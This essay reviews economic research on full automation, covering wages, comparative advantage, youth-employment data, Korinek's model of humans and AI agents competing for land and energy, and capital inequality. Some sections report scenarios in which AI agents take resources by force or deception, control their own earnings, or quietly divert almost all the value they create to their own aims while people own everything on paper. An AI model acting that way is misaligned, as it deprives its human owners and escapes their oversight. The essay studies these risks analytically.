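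Korinek and Suh find that a fixed factor could matter sooner. When they added one, such as minerals or land, that receives a tenth of income to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about ten years instead of growing forever, and labour stopped being scarce after twenty-five. But automation is the only kind of technological progress in this simulation, and improvements such as better crops or more efficient engines would delay the peak. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's, since natural resources receive a relatively small share of output.

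He sets out how full automation would affect wages in each case:

| Returns to scale | AI and people are imperfect substitutes | AI and people are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing, e.g. because land is scarce | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| Constant | Rise | Could rise or fall |
| Increasing, e.g. because a larger economy can specialise more | Rise | Rise |

"Imperfect substitutes" here means that machines can produce everything without people, but people still become more productive when there are more machines. One of Trammell's examples, leaving out the technology terms, is Y = (√K + √L)². With one unit of labour and one of capital, output is 4, the wage is 2 and the labour share is 50%. With 10,000 units of capital, output is 10,201 and the wage is 101, so wages alone make people about fifty times richer, but the labour share falls to 1%.

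Barnett's prediction belongs in the top right of the table. Restrepo assumes constant returns and perfect substitutes, which together allow wages to rise or fall, but he rules out a fall by leaving ordinary capital out of his model. Korinek and Suh's endless wage growth does not fit in the table because it requires that AI never becomes able to do everything.

In the comments on Trammell's post, a reader remarked that Barnett seemed to find wages below subsistence fairly likely, while Trammell made even a small fall in wages seem to require an odd combination of conditions. Barnett replied that they had identified almost the same conditions and that he found them plausible. Trammell said he might be the more pessimistic of the two. He worried that investors would move capital from equipment that helps workers to machines that don't need them, which can push wages towards zero even under constant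 returns. In his model, this happens if the technology for producing without people improves much faster than the technology people use. If both improve at the same rate, wages rise.

### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less other work to do it than anyone else would. Suppose an AI agent can produce either 100 pages of translation or 20 drawings in an hour, while a person can produce one page or one drawing. The agent is much faster at both, but it gives up five pages of translation for each drawing, while the person gives up only one. Both sides can therefore gain if the person draws and trades the drawings for translations.

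The person's drawing sells for at most ten cents, however, because an agent can make one for that price. An hour of drawing buys up to five pages of translation, while the person could translate only one page in that hour. This is a gain from trade, but nobody can live on ten cents an hour. Barnett makes the general point that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food.

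The reply is strongest if the agent's time is expensive. If computers are so scarce and valuable that an hour of an agent's work costs $2,000, the drawing is worth up to $100. Wages in Restrepo's model are high for this reason. But investors would then build more computers, and the price of an agent's time would fall unless they ran short of land or energy. That shortage would probably raise the price of food and housing too.

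Comparative advantage also doesn't reserve any essential job for people. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one produces both goods and sets their prices. If AI left some bottleneck work entirely to people, that work would soon hold back the rest of the economy, and automating it would become profitable.

### Horses and human company

Horses are the usual example of workers who lost their jobs to machines for good. Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* that carriages and ploughs made horses more productive before cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. In 1950 a horse's work was usually worth less than the cost of keeping it, even though it could still pull a cart and, by the logic of comparative advantage, was still relatively good at something.

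People have coped with new machines better than horses did, largely because people can learn new trades. This advantage disappears if AI can learn each new trade as quickly as people can. But people also own property and can vote, so low wages wouldn't necessarily leave them destitute.

Most horses today work in riding, racing and other leisure activities, where the customer wants a horse and not just transport. People may keep some jobs for a similar reason. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough such jobs could keep labour scarce and wages growing even after machines can do everything. If total output grew twentyfold and customers spent 5% of it on work done by people, that spending would equal the whole economy's output today.

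Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is so strong. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI system that matched the best therapists in the world, knew them perfectly and was available at any hour. He assumes that enough extra computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, which limits what people can charge for it. This is plausible for medicine, where patients mostly want to get better, but less so for a wedding or a football match, where the people taking part are much of what the audience comes to see.

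Even a strong preference for human work supports wages only if those who have it also have money. If most income went to AI agents, or to a few owners with little interest in human company, customers might spend far less than 5% on human work. Governments could also protect jobs by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh find that workers would gain significantly from this, but that the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

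### What has happened to jobs so far

Today's AI can't do all human work, so current data can't show which of these models is right. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for years before they collapse, so a healthy labour market now is compatible with very different outcomes later. Researchers can, however, use employment records to check whether AI has begun to replace people in the jobs where it is most capable.

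The most detailed American evidence comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that use ADP, from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help to automate. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others.

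Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people and appears mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help do them. Base pay has changed little. If AI already capped these wages, pay should fall too, but employers may find it easier to hire fewer people than to cut pay.

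Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. According to their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), most of that discrepancy comes from the education, health care and public administration sectors.

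The economist David Deming thinks remote work is more likely than AI to have caused the fall in junior hiring. He says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. OPB also reports a New York Fed analysis that found companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. But the gap in the payroll data remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work.

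Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect on unemployment instead. They used a national household survey up to August 2026 and compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates is usually nearly two percentage points higher in summer, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike and no significant rise relative to either group. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either. These results don't necessarily contradict the payroll data, because graduates who can't find work as programmers may take other jobs.

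Studies from other countries also disagree. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen most in the occupations where AI can do or assist with the most tasks. They found no difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had reduced hiring, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The French percentages below come from Bertheau (2026), *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*.

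| Country | Measure | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment, ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France | Permanent hires, ages 21–29, since late 2022 | −28.3% | −7.5% |
| Canada | Hiring rate, ages 15–29, 2022 to 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs less exposed to AI, the opposite of what happened in France. Germany looks more like the United States. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports figures from Germany's ifo economic research institute showing that the number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8% over the same period. But Infobae also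 describes a study by the EU agency Eurofound that found no disproportionate effect on young people across the EU. In 2025, 30.3% of newly hired young Europeans went into occupations that use AI heavily, up from 27.7% in 2019.

If AI caused the American gap, the kind of knowledge a job requires may explain why only young workers have fallen behind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has declined among young people in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well. They also find that it has grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on skills learned through practice. An AI that could fully replace people would need those skills too, and as it acquired them, a gap should open for experienced workers.

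## Could AI agents price people out of land and energy?

AI agents run on electricity and need land for data centres and power plants, so more agents could raise the price of food, housing and energy even if human wages held steady. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, modelled humans and AI agents as two populations competing for resources in the same economy.

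### People and machines as two populations

Economists usually treat people as the ones the economy produces for, and machines as equipment. Korinek describes both in the same terms. People and machines each supply labour, and each absorb resources that maintain them, improve them or add to their numbers. As he told the Darden School of Business, people consume food and machines absorb electricity, but "the basic economic function is the same". Each population changes according to

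L′ = G(x) L

where L is its size now, L′ is its size in the next period, x is the amount of resources each member absorbs, and G is a growth factor that rises with x. Subsistence is the value of x at which G equals 1 and the population holds steady. For machines, this is their running cost.

A machine can absorb resources without wanting anything or being conscious. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, counted all American investment as absorption by machines. In mid-2018, investment was 18% of GDP and human consumption was 68%. But people invest in machines mainly to produce things for people, so the resources machines absorb are not necessarily lost to people.

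The simplest version of the model has one good, which feeds people and machines alike. Its output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where T is a fixed factor such as land, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. The owners of the land receive a fraction α of output as rent.

Korinek's "human maximum" is the steady state that supports the most people. Machines receive only their subsistence, which equals what the last machine adds to output, and people receive their own wages and all the rent. Korinek suggests this could mean either that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". In the machine maximum, the machines collect the rent instead.

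### A worked example

Suppose α is 0.5, there is one unit of land, people have a productivity of 1, and a person and a machine each need one unit of output to subsist. Without machines, the land supports a population of 1. That population produces one unit of output, half of which is wages and half rent.

In this economy, one more machine would add A_m/2 to output and use 1 in upkeep, so machines benefit people only if A_m is above 2. A machine with a productivity of 1.5 does the work of one and a half people for the upkeep of one, but it still uses more output than it adds, because extra labour adds little on crowded land.

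With A_m at 4 and people owning the land, adding machines is profitable until total labour equals that of four people. Output is then 2, which supports 1.33 people and 0.67 machines. A person's wage is 0.25, a quarter of what they need to live. Total wages come to 0.33, and people survive because they also collect 1 in rent.

If the machines own the land, the rent pays for more machines until the economy settles at four machines and no people. Anyone who offered to work there would earn a wage of 0.125.

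| Machine productivity | Landowners | Output | People | Machines | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | People | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | People | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Machines | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 100 | People | 50 | 25.25 | 24.75 | 0.01 |
| 100 | Machines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.005 |

Better machines lower human wages regardless of who owns the land, but land ownership determines whether any people remain. High total output doesn't mean that people have survived, since output is twice as high in the economies without them. Korinek argues that an economy doesn't need people to buy its products, because machines can produce solely for other machines.

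In the model, as in Malthus's theory, people turn extra income into more children. People in rich countries stopped doing this with the demographic transition. If the human population instead stayed at 1 when A_m is 4, each person would have an income of 1.25 and be richer than before.

### Three conditions for human survival

Korinek then allows for many goods and a general production function, and supposes that machine productivity keeps growing. Human wages and human numbers both tend to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

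- People stay at the human maximum, which means that machines have no property rights.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into producing what people consume.
- Human labour is essential for something that machines cannot do without.

The condition about property looks stricter than it needs to be. In the worked example, if people keep a tenth of the land and machines own the rest, the land people keep supports about 0.22 people when A_m is 4 and 4.8 when it is 100, because the rent on it buys more as output grows. People would be a small minority, but not a shrinking one. If food takes a lot of land to grow, the rent might support fewer people, although they could still farm what they own. In this model, people can survive losing some of their land, provided the losses stop before they have none.

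*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes several ways machines could acquire resources. Legally, they could start with some property and accumulate more because they are more productive or more patient than people. Illegally, they could use superior intelligence to extract payments, or take resources by force. Whether human ownership could survive these pressures depends on who controls the agents and how people save.

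*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models the use of force with a "jungle economy", where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that always benefits from more resources ends up with all of them if it is stronger than each person individually. The model understates the difficulty of seizure, because property rights depend on courts, police and armies, and an AI would have to overcome many people acting together. If the AI wants less than the total, the model leaves something for people. But many agents that each want little could still use up everything, because their owners would keep adding copies as long as each one earned more than it cost to run.

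The condition that machines and people need different resources is partly met at first. Chips contain silicon, which people have little other use for. But agents also need energy, and the sunlight that falls on a field can either grow crops or power a data centre. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which solar panels and other machine infrastructure become more profitable than farming in one region after another, until most people starve.

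A rough calculation suggests that land could easily earn more from solar panels than from food crops. In *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Jones estimates that a person's food provides 121 watts, and that people get about one ten-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches their crops. One person's diet therefore takes about 1.2 million watts of sunlight. Solar panels now turn about a fifth of the sunlight they absorb into electricity, according to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*. Panels that absorbed all of that sunlight would supply about 240 kilowatts, worth roughly $100,000 a year at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Panels cost money and solar farms leave gaps between the rows, but even a tenth of that sum is more than most people spend on food in a year.

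Energy companies would have little reason to start with farmland. Penn State's *Solar Energy Potential and Utilization* includes a map showing that solar power from a few circles, each 100 km in radius, could supply the whole planet. For the farmland scenario to happen, electricity demand would have to grow enormously, and governments would have to let their citizens starve.

Food could also come to need far less land. Most of the sunlight that falls on farmland is lost in photosynthesis, in the inedible parts of plants and in feeding crops to animals. Jones puts the theoretical maximum efficiency of turning sunlight into food at about 10%, a thousand times better than today. At that efficiency, the electricity forgone to grow one person's food would be worth about $100 a year. No farm comes close to this, but research by AI agents could make it cheaper to keep people alive as well as to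 run machines.

The remaining condition, that machines need human labour, is the hardest to satisfy for long. In his 2024 paper, Korinek lists eight reasons why people might still have work after AI can do everything. He expects four of them to fade, including laws that require a human doctor or judge. Three others depend on people preferring human work, which lets people earn money from one another but not from an economy of machines. Only the last reason, that people must judge whether AI behaves in line with human values, could make machines depend on people, and only for as long as somebody requires human approval to run them.

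AI's need for human maintenance might protect people more reliably. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that share software and hardware, so that many can fail at once, and that rely partly on people to restore them. When AI cannot restore itself at all, a fall in human numbers also weakens the AI population, so it does less harm. Under the model's assumptions, AI then never drives human numbers to zero, though people may be too few or too poor to flourish. This protection can disappear once AI systems can recover without help, and AI companies have good reason to build such systems because outages are expensive.

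### How the squeeze could develop

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe the path to the long-run result, assuming that the legal and economic system survives but that people do not, or cannot, assert ownership over advanced AI. They think much the same could happen if rich people enhanced their intelligence so far that they became, in effect, a separate species.

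AI agents' rising productivity and falling cost drive the process. They become cheaper to make and run as the computing power that a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, while the biology of feeding and raising people hardly changes. In the worked example, halving a machine's running cost lowers human wages by exactly as much as doubling its productivity does.

At first, this looks like ordinary progress. There are still too few agents to affect land prices much, and people have little use for many of the materials agents need. Humanity as a whole gains from trading with them. People whose skills are no longer in demand earn less, but owners of things AI needs, such as intellectual property, become richer.

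As the agents multiply, they compete for land and energy, and prices rise beyond what most people can pay, so people consume less. Korinek and Stiglitz don't expect famine, because human fertility now depends more on choice than on nutrition. The population could still shrink over several generations if more and more couples decided they couldn't afford to give children the space, education and prospects they would want for them. Falling birth rates wouldn't prove that this was happening, because birth rates have also fallen in countries where people were getting richer.

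People could be priced out of land even if AI agents owned none of it. In an invented example, a worker earns $4,000 a month and spends $1,500 on rent and $2,500 on everything else. AI halves the price of everything else, but the rent triples to $4,500. The worker can no longer afford the flat, and the extra rent goes to a landlord who may well be human. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that workers could be priced out like this even if production used no inputs in fixed supply and wages still bought as many manufactured goods as before.

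Their example is a city where rich landowners take the best locations and workers face longer commutes. This is convincing as long as people need to live near their jobs. If AI did most of the work, people would be freer to move to places where land is cheap. Builders also respond to expensive land by putting up taller buildings, as Korinek notes in his 2024 paper. Taller buildings don't relieve a shortage of food or energy, so these shortages matter more for survival.

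Korinek suggested in 2018 that competition between AI agents and humans for resources might already have begun. He pointed to rising pay for programmers, rising land prices in Silicon Valley, labour's falling share of income and the growing savings of technology companies. These trends fit his model but are weak evidence for it, because each has a simpler explanation. Land prices in Silicon Valley, for example, could have risen because the area had restricted new housing for decades while its companies were hiring.

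### How fixed are land and energy?

The model holds the supply of T constant, but Korinek and Stiglitz accept that AI might lift one resource constraint after another. They put human energy use at about 0.1% of what the Earth receives from the Sun, which seems to be ten times too high. Jones compares worldwide use of 1.5 × 10^13 watts with 1.74 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, a ratio of about one to 10,000, and Penn State gives the same ratio. Energy use therefore has even more room to grow than Korinek and Stiglitz supposed, although capturing all of this sunlight would require covering the fields and forests.

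Space offers far more energy, since the Sun's total output is about 2.2 billion times what reaches the Earth. Jones thought that solar power from space would always cost significantly more than solar power on the ground, and at the time it cost many thousands of times as much. He also calculated how soon steady growth would use all of the Sun's output. The table extends his method to growth of 18% a year, the rate at which the economy grows after full automation in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios.

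| Annual growth in energy use | Years until use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | Further years until use equals the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 840 | 1,970 |
| 2.8% | 330 | 780 |
| 18% | 56 | 130 |

More efficient chips and engines would lengthen these periods by letting output grow faster than energy use, but heat could shorten them. UC San Diego describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy in which energy use on Earth keeps growing as it has in the past, and waste heat alone brings the surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy meant this to show why such growth must stop, not as a prediction. The calculation applies above all to fusion and to power beamed from space, which add heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive.

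Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits growth. In a mailing-list post, *Re: accept no limits*, Sandberg (1996) pointed out that exponential growth must eventually give way to growth as the cube of time, because that is how fast the reachable volume expands. After 300 years of expansion at the speed of light, this volume grows by 1% a year, and after 3,000 years by only 0.1%.

Hanson had made much the same point as Barnett about the limits of growth in a 2009 blog post, *Limits To Growth*. Even over 10,000 years, a third of the period Barnett used, growth of 1% a year would make an economy about 10^43 times larger. If people could use all the energy from every star in the galaxy, each unit of energy would still have to produce more than 10^18 times as much economic output as it does now. Hanson's own example assumed that the world economy would keep doubling every fifteen years,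 which would multiply it by 10^200 over the same 10,000 years, while the galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms.

Caplan had objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter, so growth could continue in virtual worlds where everyone presides over a private utopia. Hanson replied that growth by a factor of 10^200, spread over all the atoms in the galaxy, would need each atom to support, for example, one person living 10^140 times better than people do today. If a life were 10^140 times better than subsistence, someone at subsistence with an ordinary dislike of risk would choose a gamble on it over the certainty of today's average income, even if winning required rolling 69 ten-sided dice and having every one come up 1. Hanson doubts that any experience could be worth that much to a human being.

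Hanson makes the stronger case in this exchange, but the Malthusian argument doesn't depend on it. Even if virtual goods kept gaining value forever, people would still need food, and every additional agent would still need hardware and electricity. Matt, a commenter on Econlib, pointed out that a virtual world has its own version of the problem, because the same computers can run either more minds or a richer world for the existing ones.

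None of these limits is close at today's growth rates, and they don't determine prices this century. Those depend on whether the number of agents grows faster than the supply of energy and usable land. Power stations take years to build, so energy could become expensive long before anyone had used a hundredth of the sunlight. High prices would also encourage people to build more power stations, and prices could then fall. They would stay high permanently only if agents kept multiplying until new sources of energy were no longer available or were too expensive to be worth using.

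Hanson concluded that, within the next million years, economic growth must fall below the rate at which populations can grow. He also expected people to evolve a resistance to whatever now keeps birth rates low, and so return to subsistence. *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) replies that culture may keep changing faster than genes and keep holding fertility down. This is a reasonable hope for humans, but it doesn't apply to AI agents, whose numbers depend on whether somebody finds another copy worth paying for.

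## Can people keep their share by owning capital?

Today people own all the AI agents, data centres, land and power stations, directly or through companies and governments. Low wages and high rents therefore needn't make people poor, since they could also be collecting the profits and rents.

### Living on capital instead of wages

In 1994, Hanson expected brain emulations to reduce what ordinary people could earn but to increase total wealth, by which he meant the market value of everything that produces income, including company shares, real estate and people's own skills. He argued that anyone who owned a share of everything would gain more from the increase than they lost in wages, and could "stop working, yet get richer and richer."

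For this to work, ems have to spend a large part of their wages repaying the loans that funded their creation, and most people have to own shares in the firms that make those loans. Hanson thought lenders could get their money back if the law let them blacklist a whole family of copies after one copy deliberately defaulted. For people with little besides their ability to work, he suggested a market in future wages. A young programmer could sell a tenth of her lifetime pay for shares in mutual funds, which would still pay her if software replaced her. She would have to sell early, though, because nobody would pay much for a share of her wages once they expected those wages to collapse.

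In a footnote, Hanson recommends the same preparation in case AI arrives before emulations. *Superintelligence 17* also favours investing early in capital that will become profitable, but adds that not everyone has the money to do so.

Caplan wrote on Econlib (2011) that he and Hanson, who disagree about much else, almost completely agreed on this point. He summarized it as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who argued that population growth makes people better off. Robots would have to live on their wages, while people would also own land, capital and the robots. A reader replied that the future looked good only for humans who already owned a lot.

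How much capital a household needs to live without wages depends on the return. Suppose, with invented figures, that capital earns 20% a year and the household spends $15,000 a year. It needs $75,000 to break even. If it starts with $100,000, it has more than $1 million after twenty years, but if it starts with $50,000, it has $350 left after six. Many families could miss the boom because they had to sell their shares early on to buy food.

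### Most people own very little

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will be right about a fully automated economy. In the past, when the rich bought more hammers, there weren't enough hands to use them all, so each hammer earned less and each pair of hands earned more. Robots can use the extra hammers, so returns stay high and workers no longer catch up.

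Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But company shares are the assets most likely to gain from AI, and their ownership is even more unequal, with a coefficient above 0.9.

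| American households, by wealth | Share of all publicly traded stock, 2023 | Average holding (overall average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 |
| Poorest half | 1% | 0.02 |

On these figures, the average household in the richest 1% owns 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the poorest half. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. About a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own, so no rate of return will help them.

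Real estate, mostly people's own homes, makes up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house one of the worst assets to hold, because it doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Little of its value comes from the land, since the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But a house is better as insurance than as an investment. The worker in the earlier example whose rent tripled could have stayed if he had owned the flat.

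If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax, Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They think that in practice inequality would probably keep rising, because rich people save more and can invest in fast-growing private firms that small savers can't. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of unpublished technology, whose value only large investors can afford to investigate. AI could narrow the gap between large and small investors by making private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

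A family that spent its capital would have no wages to rebuild it with. Poor countries would also lose their way of catching up, which has been to import equipment for their workers to use. Once workers were no longer needed, each country would stay roughly as far behind in capital per person as it was. Oil and minerals would help only a little, since natural resources account for about 5% of world income.

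Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that he kept losing track of the essay's separate strands, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and whether some investors earn higher returns. Records of current share ownership show that most people couldn't live on their investments unless those grew enormously. The prediction that inequality will keep widening is less secure, because it depends on how people save and invest in an economy nobody has seen.

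Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. One assumption in Trammell and Patel's essay is that the owners will be human. A co-author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting on the essay, expects people's share of capital to fall to roughly zero. The comment cites *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which argues that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, that index funds can't track these efficiently, and that AI systems will know more than people about which ones to buy.

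### Can agents that earn only their running cost save?

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Tom Davidson responds in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, that if AI agents receive no wages, all income is capital income and goes to the human owners. If agents do receive wages, competition may push these down to running cost. Such agents couldn't save, so people would keep all the income above the agents' upkeep, as in Korinek's human maximum.

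Davidson also doubts that competition would turn agents into owners. A person can compete by letting agents run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. But he expects these profits to go to a small fraction of humanity.

One objection in the discussion of Davidson's post is that the same reasoning would have reassured monkeys about humans. Humans also tended to multiply until they were at subsistence, and people with no savings still cleared the forests. The comparison suggests that a poor population can still do harm. But monkeys had no legal claim to the forest, and nobody grew food to sell to them. People who own land can charge the agents rent for as long as the agents or their owners have to pay.

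Another objection is that, by this logic, no company could grow, because competition should push its revenue down to its costs. Yet some companies earn more than their costs for years, helped by economies of scale or by products that become more useful as more people use them. Some agents could do the same and reinvest the surplus. The reply was that AI pay probably won't fall exactly to the agents' running costs, just as human pay rarely fell exactly to subsistence, but it could come close.

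The objection is correct even if exceptions are few. In the earlier wage formula, a premium of ten cents an hour came to $500 million across a million copies. If the copies kept that money and pursued a common aim, they would together have as much capital as a large investment fund, though each copy would have only $500. Pay at running cost therefore makes it slow and difficult for AI agents to become owners, but only a law against AI property would rule it out. Davidson would want a human to ultimately own any AI-run company unless there were strong evidence that its agents were deeply aligned, meaning that they reliably pursued what people want.

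Agents could also divert resources without owning anything. A company run by agents might order more computers than its work required and record them as a business expense. In the most pessimistic scenario Davidson describes, people have to use agents to stay competitive, and the agents direct more than 99% of the value they create to their own aims and pass on the rest. People might still own everything on paper, but almost none of the resources would be used on their behalf. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thinks it unlikely, partly because people would have years to notice and could use AI to improve the agents.

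### What different growth rates do

Suppose that people own 99% of all capital and AI agents own 1%. If people's capital grows by 20% a year and the agents' by 30%, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth after t years is

(1/99) × (1.3/1.2)^t

After about 57 years, people own only half of the world's capital but are about 35,000 times richer than when they started.

| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth (start = 1) |
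|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 20 | 95% | 38 |
| 40 | 80% | 1,470 |
| 57 | 50% | 35,000 |
| 80 | 14% | 2.2 million |
| 100 | 3% | 83 million |

For decades, hardly anyone would notice the change in shares. The later rows are calculations rather than forecasts, because growth this fast would soon run into the energy limits described earlier.

The difference in growth rates matters more than how little capital the agents start with. If the agents' capital grew by 21% a year instead of 30%, they would take about 550 years to catch up.

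People could protect their share without much sacrifice if the gap arose only because they spend more of their income. For example, both groups might earn 30%, with people spending a third of their income and agents reinvesting all of theirs. If people held their spending at its first-year level, they would always own at least 98.5% of all capital. If they let it rise by 10% a year, doubling about every seven years, they would still keep 98%. Their share would fall towards zero only if their spending grew as fast as their wealth.

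Saving does much less to preserve people's share if they earn lower returns than the agents, for example because the agents find better investments or invest in private firms earlier. If people's investments earn 20% and the agents' earn 30%, even saving every cent can't close the gap. Davidson expects people to try to match the agents' returns by hiring AI advisers, which depends on the advisers being loyal.

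Trammell and Patel conclude that the world will eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving, and take the right amount of risk. The right amount is set by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For example, an investment that is equally likely to double or to lose 60% each year has an average return of 20%, but someone who stakes everything on it every year will almost certainly be ruined in the end. Someone who stakes a third of their wealth each year typically grows richer by about 3% a year.

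People have the advantage of starting out richest. The other traits might suit AI agents better, since an agent won't spend its savings in retirement or leave them to heirs who squander them. Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to commit an AI agent to a fixed policy than to commit a person to one.

### A human economy beside an AI economy

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers what happens if AI agents control their own earnings but respect human property. Companies under competitive pressure might give the agents this control, or the agents might take it. The agents could hold assets as legal persons, through human "puppets" or illegally. People and agents would then both accumulate physical capital, in what the paper calls a dual economy.

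Growiec and colleagues expect the fraction of physical capital that AI owns, ζ_K, to rise towards 1, so that the human fraction tends to zero. This happens without anyone taking anything from people, because growth speeds up and the AI economy captures an increasing part of it, while the human economy grows much more slowly. Inequality among people might even decline again, because human work would still earn something in the human economy.

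The paper doesn't derive this result from a model of saving, since it leaves open what people prefer and how markets work. Its production model also gives some reason to doubt the result. Once AI can replace people in every task, machines such as computers and robots become the bottleneck, and nearly all income goes to their owners, who could be people. The shares going to labour and AI software both fall towards zero, so an agent that owned only itself would earn a vanishing share of total income.

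The human fraction will vanish anyway only if agents save more or invest better than people, or if people keep their capital in the slow economy. The dual economy resembles the last case, since human-owned capital is used there with human labour and simple AI tools. If people could instead rent their computers to the AI economy or buy shares in its companies, they would earn its returns. The freedom to invest in the fast-growing AI economy may therefore matter as much to people as legal protection of what they already own.

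### Does a falling share matter if people get richer?

A person who is 35,000 times richer can buy more of the goods that factories can make in any quantity, however much wealth others have. But the amount of land is fixed, so how much people can buy depends on how their wealth compares with the agents' wealth. If people and agents spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, people's share of the land will equal their share of the wealth.

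In the table, people would be 83 million times richer after a hundred years but could afford only 3% of the land, or about 600 square metres each for eight billion people. They could bid for more by spending a larger part of their budgets on land, and agents might prefer to put their data centres in orbit. But however much the economy grows, people and agents can't both have most of the land.

However, people start out owning the land, so they don't need to outbid anyone for it. A reader of Caplan's post on Econlib argued that those with enough land to feed and house themselves would be safe, while everyone else would face exorbitant rents. This is a good reason to follow Hanson's advice to hold a mix of assets that includes real estate. Shares in AI companies may grow faster, but land that a family keeps and lives on remains useful to them whatever happens to prices. Even this protection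 could fail if taxes on the land rose with its value.

Influence over laws is scarce in a similar way, because one side's gain is usually the other's loss. If agents could spend money on lobbying, people with 3% of all wealth might face opponents with thirty times as much to spend. In a democracy where only people could vote, votes would count for more than money. A few very rich people could also outspend everybody else. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a ruling caste with less reason to care about other humans. Losing political influence would also threaten the income of people who live on capital, because the law determines what they own.

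### Would AI agents respect human property?

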